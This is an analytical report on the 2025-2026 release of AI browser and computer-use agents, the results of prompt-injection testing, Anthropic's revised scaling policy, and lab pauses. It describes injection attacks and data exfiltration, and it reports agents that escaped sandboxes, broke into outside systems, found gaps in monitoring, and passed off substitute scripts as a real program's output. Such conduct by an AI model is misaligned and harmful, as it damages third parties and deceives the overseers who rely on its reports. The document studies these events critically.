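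OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. The agent always asked before completing a financial transaction, and it asked before consequential actions in general 91% of the time, about as often as Operator. But the agent, which was offered to more people than Operator, refused only 89% of requests for high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. Operator had refused 98% when it ran on o3, a newer OpenAI model than the one it launched with.

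### A precautionary rating for biology

OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could, but its earlier models had been close to the threshold. It reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together put a model over the threshold.

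The tests supported some concern. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found the agent better than earlier models at combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single answer.

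Other results were weaker. The agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard virology questions. When it could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but expected beginners to need practical skills it could not supply. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

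Most of this evidence concerns people with some training, whereas the threshold concerns novices, so the rating was a precaution. Because of it, OpenAI added always-on classifiers and other automated monitors, and trained the agent to refuse requests for knowledge that could serve both research and weapons. It also had biology specialists attack the safeguards and offered payments to outsiders who found flaws. OpenAI announced all this on launch day.

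Eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for nearly the same reasons. Both companies accepted extra burdens at a catastrophic-risk threshold before they had proof of danger, as the weak version of the structure claim predicts. But their legal forms differ, so the decision is not evidence for Anthropic's structure in particular. Each company had written down its threshold in advance, which may have mattered more than who elected its board.

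### Anthropic's slower release in the browser

Anthropic took a narrower approach with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension it later renamed Claude in Chrome. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers to Max, a plan that started at $100 a month, and invited others to join a waiting list. The extension could see the current page, click buttons and fill in forms. It asked for permission before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial, adult and piracy websites.

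Anthropic now called browser-using AI "inevitable", a view it had only implied in October 2024, and said the arrival of other companies' agents made the safety work especially urgent. But it would not release the extension generally until it had fixed some known weaknesses. In one test, Claude followed instructions in an email disguised as a security notice and deleted the user's messages without asking. Anthropic's new defences stopped that attack, but about one in nine test attacks still worked.

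Willison (2025) called this "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such a product would be a good idea. The rate applied to an optional mode that Anthropic did not recommend, in which Claude took most actions without asking.

Anthropic clearly released the pilot later and to fewer people than OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Some of the difference reflects the design, because ChatGPT agent worked on OpenAI's computers while Claude worked in a browser where the user might already be logged in to accounts. OpenAI removed that design difference in October when it released Atlas, its own browser with a built-in agent. Atlas was free worldwide on Macs, and Plus subscribers could use the agent immediately. Anthropic did not open its extension to all Max subscribers until 24 November, or to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans until 18 December.

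Anthropic also had less to lose than OpenAI from being cautious in this market, since it earned most of its revenue from businesses and developers. It was less cautious with those customers. It had been selling developers its older computer-use feature for ten months without a waiting list, and its own tests showed that this feature was easier to hijack than the extension with its new defences.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. It paused on some sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching, and users could run it logged out of their accounts. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

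### Google's developer model and Chrome

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use two weeks before Atlas and almost a year after Anthropic's computer-use feature. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) explains that developers could try it through Google's API. Versions of it already powered Project Mariner. Google had optimized the model for browsers, and it did not yet support desktop control.

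A separate safety service checked each action before the developer's software carried it out. Google's terms also barred developers from bypassing human confirmation where Google required it. That was stricter than Anthropic's 2024 release, which only recommended human oversight.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) treats the model as outside the scope of a Frontier Safety Framework assessment because it could only operate browser and mobile interfaces. Google relied on safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it was built on. OpenAI, by contrast, had tested Operator to see whether browser access helped with a step towards a biological weapon. Google's reasoning is hard to accept in full, since a browser gives an agent access to suppliers, rented computers and online software.

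Google released its agent to consumers in January 2026. Tabriz announced "auto browse" in *The new era of browsing*. It could compare hotel prices, fill in forms and, if the user allowed it, log in with saved passwords. It asked for confirmation before making purchases or posting on social media. Only paying subscribers in the US could use it, according to Chrome's announcement of 28 January, as reproduced by ForkLog. By then, Claude's extension had been available on all of Anthropic's paid plans for almost six weeks.

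Google had prepared defences for the release. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, identified indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to every browser agent and noted that even a user review could contain an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* listed a second model that checks whether the agent's actions serve the user's goal, stronger isolation between websites, and confirmation prompts.

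### Claude Cowork and the user's own desktop

Anthropic moved faster outside the browser. In January 2026 it released a research preview of Claude Cowork, which brought the methods of Claude Code to people who do not program. A user chose a folder and described a job, such as turning receipts into a spreadsheet, and Claude read, created and changed the files. It worked inside a virtual machine, so it could not reach the rest of the disk.

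Within days, the security firm PromptArmor showed that, despite this sandbox, instructions hidden in a document could make Cowork send the user's files to an attacker. The virtual machine blocked most of the internet but allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, so the attacker could make Claude upload the files through the API to the attacker's account.

In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude operate the whole desktop from Cowork and Claude Code, using the mouse and keyboard when it lacked a more direct connection to a program. Claude asked permission before using each new application. Anthropic had started with a small pilot for Chrome, but it skipped that step here and let subscribers on the cheapest paid plan try the feature.

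Anthropic had sold this feature to developers in October 2024, when it advised keeping Claude in a dedicated virtual machine, away from sensitive data. Now the feature ran on a customer's own computer. Atlas's agent, by contrast, could not open other applications. Google gave developers desktop control in June 2026 (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*).

### OSWorld scores pass the human baseline

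Agents became much better at using computers during this period. On the OSWorld benchmark, the first Claude to use a computer had scored 14.9% and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent 38.1%. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 42.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.4%, according to self-reported scores that Google DeepMind collected.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4. In the original OSWorld study, computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them. OSWorld-Verified is a July 2025 edition in which the benchmark's developers repaired faulty tasks, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, although the repairs alone could not explain a fivefold rise. A harder version, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June 2026.

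Benchmark scores also depend on who runs the test. On the official leaderboard for WebVoyager, the set of tasks on live websites, Google's model scored 88.9% and OpenAI's agent scored 87.0%. When Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, ran the test, Google's model scored 79.9% and OpenAI's agent scored 61.0%, so Google's lead was about 19 points instead of 2.

This progress weakened one of Anthropic's original reasons for releasing early, which was that its model was not yet good enough to be very dangerous. An agent that completes three-quarters of its tasks can also complete more of the tasks a malicious web page gives it, so agents had to get better at resisting prompt injection.

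### What the labs published about prompt injection

Anthropic published the most complete series of test results. For the August 2025 pilot, it ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in the mode that skipped most confirmations. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a set of four browser-specific attacks, such as form fields that people could not see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

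In November, Anthropic reported a different test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of cases with the model alone, 7.6% with the pilot's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the software around the model, especially classifiers that scanned incoming content for hidden commands.

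An attacker who can send a thousand emails can succeed even if the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because attacks that fail in a well-defended situation tend to keep failing there.

Anthropic later replaced this test too, switching to stronger attacks from professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company's 2026 announcement of the extension's full release, reports that no attack in the original evaluation still worked on three of Anthropic's newest models, even without extra safeguards. Against Opus 4.5, the new attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025.

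The same model with safeguards from the same month thus scored 1.4% on one test and 16.7% on another. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning setting and how it graded results, so the difference in attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, the safeguards had blocked more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, and they made almost no difference in the second. They had worked mainly against techniques Anthropic already knew about.

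Newer safeguards did much better on the harder test. Claude Opus 5 let through 3.8% of attacks on its own and none with the new safeguards, while Claude Fable 5 let through 0.3% with them. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all involved minor harm. Based on these results, it also let Claude act in the browser without asking the user each time, with a classifier checking every action against the user's request.

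Published attack success rates for Opus 4.8, an intermediate model, vary. Press reports on its system card gave rates of 31.5% before safeguards and 0.5% after them. Anthropic gives a rate of less than 0.08% on its help page for the Chrome extension, based on an internal test that combines known attack techniques.

Unlike the others, OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent measure how often the model resisted an attack, without the monitors and confirmation prompts that customers also had. The table converts OpenAI's figures into failure rates.

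| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, model alone | With further safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, August 2025: 123 fixed cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Anthropic, November 2025: adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, 2026: professional testers' attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Anthropic, 2026: professional testers' attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
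| OpenAI, July 2025: irrelevant instructions on screen | ChatGPT agent | 5% | Not given |
| OpenAI, July 2025: stealing data already in the conversation | ChatGPT agent | 22% | Not given |
| OpenAI, July 2025: fetching data and then stealing it | ChatGPT agent | 33% | Not given |

ChatGPT agent was better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions. It was slightly worse than the o3 version of Operator at protecting data already in the conversation, and clearly worse when the attack told it to fetch the data first, failing 33% of the time compared with 25% for Operator. The two data-protection tests mattered most because the new agent could reach more private data than Operator. OpenAI's other defences may have compensated for the weaker results, but the company did not publish a failure rate for the complete system.

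Google disclosed less about its computer-use products. The Gemini 2.5 card lists prompt injection as a risk but gives no success rate. Quiros wrote that Google had trained Gemini 3.5 Flash against such attacks, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had published no research or test results to support this. Google DeepMind (2025) had written more fully about Gemini's defences in general and recommended testing them with adaptive attacks. According to Google's *Computer use*, developers have to switch on some protections themselves, including the scan for hidden instructions in screenshots.

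These results are not a basis for ranking the labs, because each company chose its own attacks and ran them on its own product. A lab that looks harder for attacks will report a worse number. Anthropic counted successes per case or per attack that reached the model, while OpenAI drew some of its examples from earlier testing and generated others artificially. The failures also differ in severity, since an agent can fail one of OpenAI's tests by following a harmless, irrelevant instruction, while Anthropic's failures included a harm as serious as a deleted inbox. A fair comparison would need one outside tester to run the same adaptive attacks on the finished products, with their confirmation prompts in place.

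The labs can still be compared on what they told customers. Anthropic gave injection rates before and after safeguards, measured them again later, and reported that its old safeguards had failed a harder test. OpenAI described its model in detail but not the complete product, and Google gave no rate at launch. This contrast is better evidence for the middle version of the structure claim than the 2024 release, when Anthropic published no injection rate. Anthropic's disclosure also helps its sales, since most of the numbers improved.

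### OpenAI's admission about prompt injection

On 22 December 2025, two months after releasing Atlas, OpenAI described a security update in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. The company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

OpenAI had trained a language model to find attacks on the Atlas agent. The model wrote an injection and sent it to a simulator, which returned a full record of how the agent would have reacted, including its private reasoning. The model then revised the injection and tried again, often several times. Seeing the agent's reasoning gave OpenAI an advantage over outside criminals, who cannot see it. The model found a class of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

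In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It kept the product available and did not say how often the attacks succeeded before or after the update. It advised users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as dealing with all their email. The advice is sensible, but following it rules out many of the tasks people would want a browser agent to do.

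Selling a product with a permanent security risk can be reasonable. Banks offer online payments although they will never eliminate fraud, but they know roughly how much they lose and usually refund the customer. Atlas users had no published figure for the risk, and they could not take back a resignation letter once the chief executive had read it.

Anthropic's position was much the same. When it opened its Chrome extension to all Max subscribers in November, it wrote that prompt injection was far from solved, that no browser agent was immune and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Both companies decided they could release before solving the problem, but they differed in how many people they exposed while their defences were weakest.

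### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of the wider market, documented 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could pursue complex goals with limited supervision, act on their surroundings and handle general tasks. An agent also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a large or otherwise significant developer. Twelve of the 30 were chat products, five were browser agents and 13 were tools for automating business work.

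The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies. At least two researchers checked each entry. The index measures what companies disclose, because the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave each developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

Developers disclosed little about the safety of their agents. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing was found for 23. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but few companies had evaluated the complete agent built around the model.

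The three labs disclosed more about safety than the other developers. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (In a case study they count only ChatGPT agent and Google's model, so the category is loose.) Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. They documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

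OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was the only product that signed its web requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify which agent was visiting. Most developers did not say that their agents identified themselves as AI by default, and six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

The first index, which included Claude's computer-use feature, covered 67 systems in less depth than the second and found a published safety policy for about a fifth of them. In the second, half the agents had a safety framework. The researchers had changed their criteria to favour widely used products and large companies, which are more likely to publish such policies, so the increase may not show progress. Both editions found the same shortage of information about safety, and the number of qualifying agents was growing faster each year.

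A full entry in the index does not show that a product is safe. Claude Code had all eight fields filled in, but it was one of eight agents for which the researchers recorded security incidents or concerns. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use counts as agent-specific safety documentation, although it contains no injection rate and excludes the model from a frontier safety assessment.

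## Revised safety policies, unauthorized agent actions and pauses, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its central commitment to pause. Six weeks later it withheld its most capable model from general release, although the policy did not require this. Over the following months, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organizations' systems, and both companies suspended parts of their research.

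### What the new policy removed and added

Anthropic's old safety policy made a single set of commitments. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, has two lists: the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list on its own.

The two lists nearly agree on models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models. The lists differ much more on models that could help an expert team make a weapon far deadlier than past pandemics. For these, the industry list calls for protections that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, probably including security at about Level 4 on the RAND research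 institute's scale, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The old policy had set no threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain either removal in the policy. Removing cyber operations looks worse in hindsight, since the most serious incidents with the labs' agents that summer were computer break-ins.

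Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI research capability. In 2025 it had split the threshold in two, and a model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

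In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety targets on which it publicly grades its own progress, though it describes them as goals, not hard commitments. By early April it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These two only required Anthropic to start projects and write a report, so meeting them is weak evidence of how it will do on the harder ones.

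Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report must give an overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Independent reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outsider could not judge the conclusions.

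### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to make its models safe and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The announcement of the new policy adds three practical difficulties. Anthropic could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold, though it had hoped that crossings would be clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still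 ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

The second difficulty was that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth and taken little interest in safety rules. Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest standards by itself. RAND had described Level 5, the highest of its security levels, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

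Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

These reasons are credible, but they would also suit a company that only wanted to keep selling. The competitive argument holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Anthropic has believed this since at least 2023, but none of the difficulties it lists is evidence for that belief.

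### When Anthropic must now delay a release

The new policy still requires delays in some cases, but only for models it calls "highly capable", which for now means those above the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Policy of October 2024 | Policy of February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic cannot put the required safeguards in place | Find interim measures that give equal assurance, or withdraw the model | No general duty to delay |
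| A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | No special rule | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic's protections are as good as theirs |

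Williams and Freund describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Neither of the remaining duties to delay applies in a close race where at least one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic can then go ahead if it publishes a Risk Report in which it acknowledges the danger and compares its models and safeguards with its rivals'. The duties apply mainly when a delay would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position, because it is far ahead or because everyone else is being equally careful.

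Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether it allowed Anthropic to pause at all. On 2 April the company added a clarification that it could pause whenever it saw fit. By July, Anthropic was saying it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy did not list. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has followed it.

The rewrite strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make most deployment decisions and inform the board and the trust afterwards. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must now approve the Risk Report. On 29 April, Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings.

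The trustees therefore gained a formal right to withhold approval when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The right is limited because the executives judge whether the argument about rivals plays a major role in their decision. If they conclude that it does not, they do not need the trust's approval.

In July Anthropic also stopped promising to share the unredacted Risk Report with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will see it, because some of the contents are so sensitive. That may be sensible for a growing company, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if a public version is misleading.

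### How critics and defenders read the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his personal views, he wrote that some people would be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he conceded that it had been easy to get the opposite impression.

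Williams and Freund were more critical, and thought Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding without correcting them. The first version of the policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024.

They also worried that Anthropic would have less reason to hold back a dangerous model. A company that breaks a promise to pause can expect a scandal and perhaps action by a regulator, but it will probably attract much less attention if it made no such promise and publishes a long document conceding that the risk is too high before releasing the model. They feared that other labs, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would copy the retreat without the new reporting duties. They argued that if Anthropic really thought the problem was one of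 collective action, it should be pressing harder for regulation.

Even so, on balance they came to support the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it state its limits honestly rather than make a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

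Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was harsher, listing the new policy among reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October. It also includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is now the company's view, it is nearly the opposite of the second-best policy that some of its early supporters believed in.

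Defenders are right that the old commitment was conditional, but that means neither version is a good example of structural restraint. The board could approve both the 2024 exception and the 2026 rewrite without the trust's agreement. Anthropic's own management was able to propose removing the most important written limit on the company's releases, and it did so.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release because of this large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reasoned that a model good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so defenders should have it first.

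This decision was costly, since Anthropic held back a better product than the one it was selling. It was also voluntary. According to the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", as quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*.

People on the forum drew opposite conclusions from that sentence. One critic took it to mean that the RSP had failed to stop a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, because the policy was about catastrophe and Anthropic might have found a narrower danger that called for a limited release. Both readings fit the policy's text. Version 3.0 had no cyber threshold, so a model whose main danger was hacking could not have crossed one.

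Anthropic's policy requires that when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. The company accepted that Mythos Preview was such a model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that the company missed the deadline for this discussion. If so, Anthropic broke a minor rule of its policy, though it went well beyond the policy's requirements on access.

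The restriction on the public lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. The public could now use a model more capable overall than the one Anthropic had withheld in April, but not for the tasks that had caused the concern.

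Anthropic said in the system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier, saying the new wording would more closely match the threat it was concerned about. Although the timing invites suspicion, crossing the threshold would not have stopped the release, because Anthropic's plan for models that crossed it was to extend its existing protections.

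Amodei later cited the delay of Mythos as evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices. Mowshowitz agreed that the examples on Amodei's list had cost the company a lot, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to act as it did. Mythos Preview is still the clearest case since the first Claude of Anthropic withholding a finished model from the public, and, as in 2022, no written rule required it to do so.

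### Agents in other organizations' systems

Criminals used Claude Code to break into companies in 2025. In the 2026 incidents, the labs were running the agents themselves, mostly to find out how dangerous they were, and no outside attacker directed the agents.

The largest took place on 11–13 July, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity skills. Its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation or with its cooperation, counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would score them.

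Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible. It published its full technical report on 26 August.

OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. By 4 July, its agents had already caused an outage in one of its internal systems, and some of them had found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The attack began within a week.

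The behaviour also fits what OpenAI had seen in a model built for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. OpenAI reported in July that this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Persistence makes an agent useful on long programming jobs, so a lab cannot simply train it away.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September.

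In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that Claude had bad goals. This explanation is partly plausible, because a tester who tells an agent to break into a practice target and accidentally gives it access to a real one is largely to blame. But an agent with good judgment would notice signs that a target is real and stop, and a company that wants customers to leave its agents unsupervised needs those agents to have that judgment.

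Two more cases at OpenAI became public in late September. The Associated Press reported that agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported the second case within five days, much faster than Anthropic had reported its first three cases.

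There were probably many more smaller incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). That figure comes from a broad review of past activity that OpenAI began after July, so it partly reflects how thoroughly the company searched, and a lab that searched its records less thoroughly would have less to report.

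### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own research in response.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with work resuming case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
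| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the training, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |

The August pause resulted from the attack on Hugging Face and from OpenAI's finding on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored more of the models' tool use. If an alert suggests that an agent has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes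 that it is a false alarm.

The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company has an interest in saying so, but a pause of this kind does use up time on very expensive hardware.

It did not prevent the September incident. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its improved environments. Some reached the live internet through unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, including one in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after an 11-day pause. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

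That reassurance depends on the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two organizations had not verified this. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

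On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Staying within the limits a user sets is an ordinary requirement for an agent. On the published evidence, the decision to shelve Astra is OpenAI's closest parallel to Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview. It goes further in one respect, because OpenAI acted on a fault in the agent's behavior and not only on what the model could help an attacker do.

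None of these measures took existing agents off the market. OpenAI's September announcement was broad enough to cover any use of tools by its most capable models, but the company later described only training and internal use as resuming. It had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, less than a month after finding that the model might be critically dangerous. The public version refused advanced hacking requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it announced its own pause. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began presenting its shares to investors the next day.

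The companies had some reason to treat research and sales differently, because the break-ins happened in tests designed to bring out hacking skills, sometimes with safeguards removed, and customers do not normally use agents that way. But customers use the same models, which have the same tendency to keep going past a limit.

### Who took the decisions

The published accounts mostly name the company as the decision-maker. OpenAI paused training and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but neither has said who proposed its decision, who objected, or whether anyone outside management had to agree.

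The best available evidence about how Anthropic made its decisions on Mythos Preview is its procedures. The forum post quotes Anthropic's system card as saying that updates to Risk Reports generally go through the same process as the reports themselves. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer therefore probably approved the risk analysis of Mythos Preview. Since the RSP did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, that decision fell under management's ordinary authority over products, and the trust has no documented role in it.

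Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of how the company is doing against its charter, ends with a commentary by the trustees. This gives them a public voice but far less influence than a vote on releases would, and neither the trust nor the board has a documented role in Anthropic's summer pauses.

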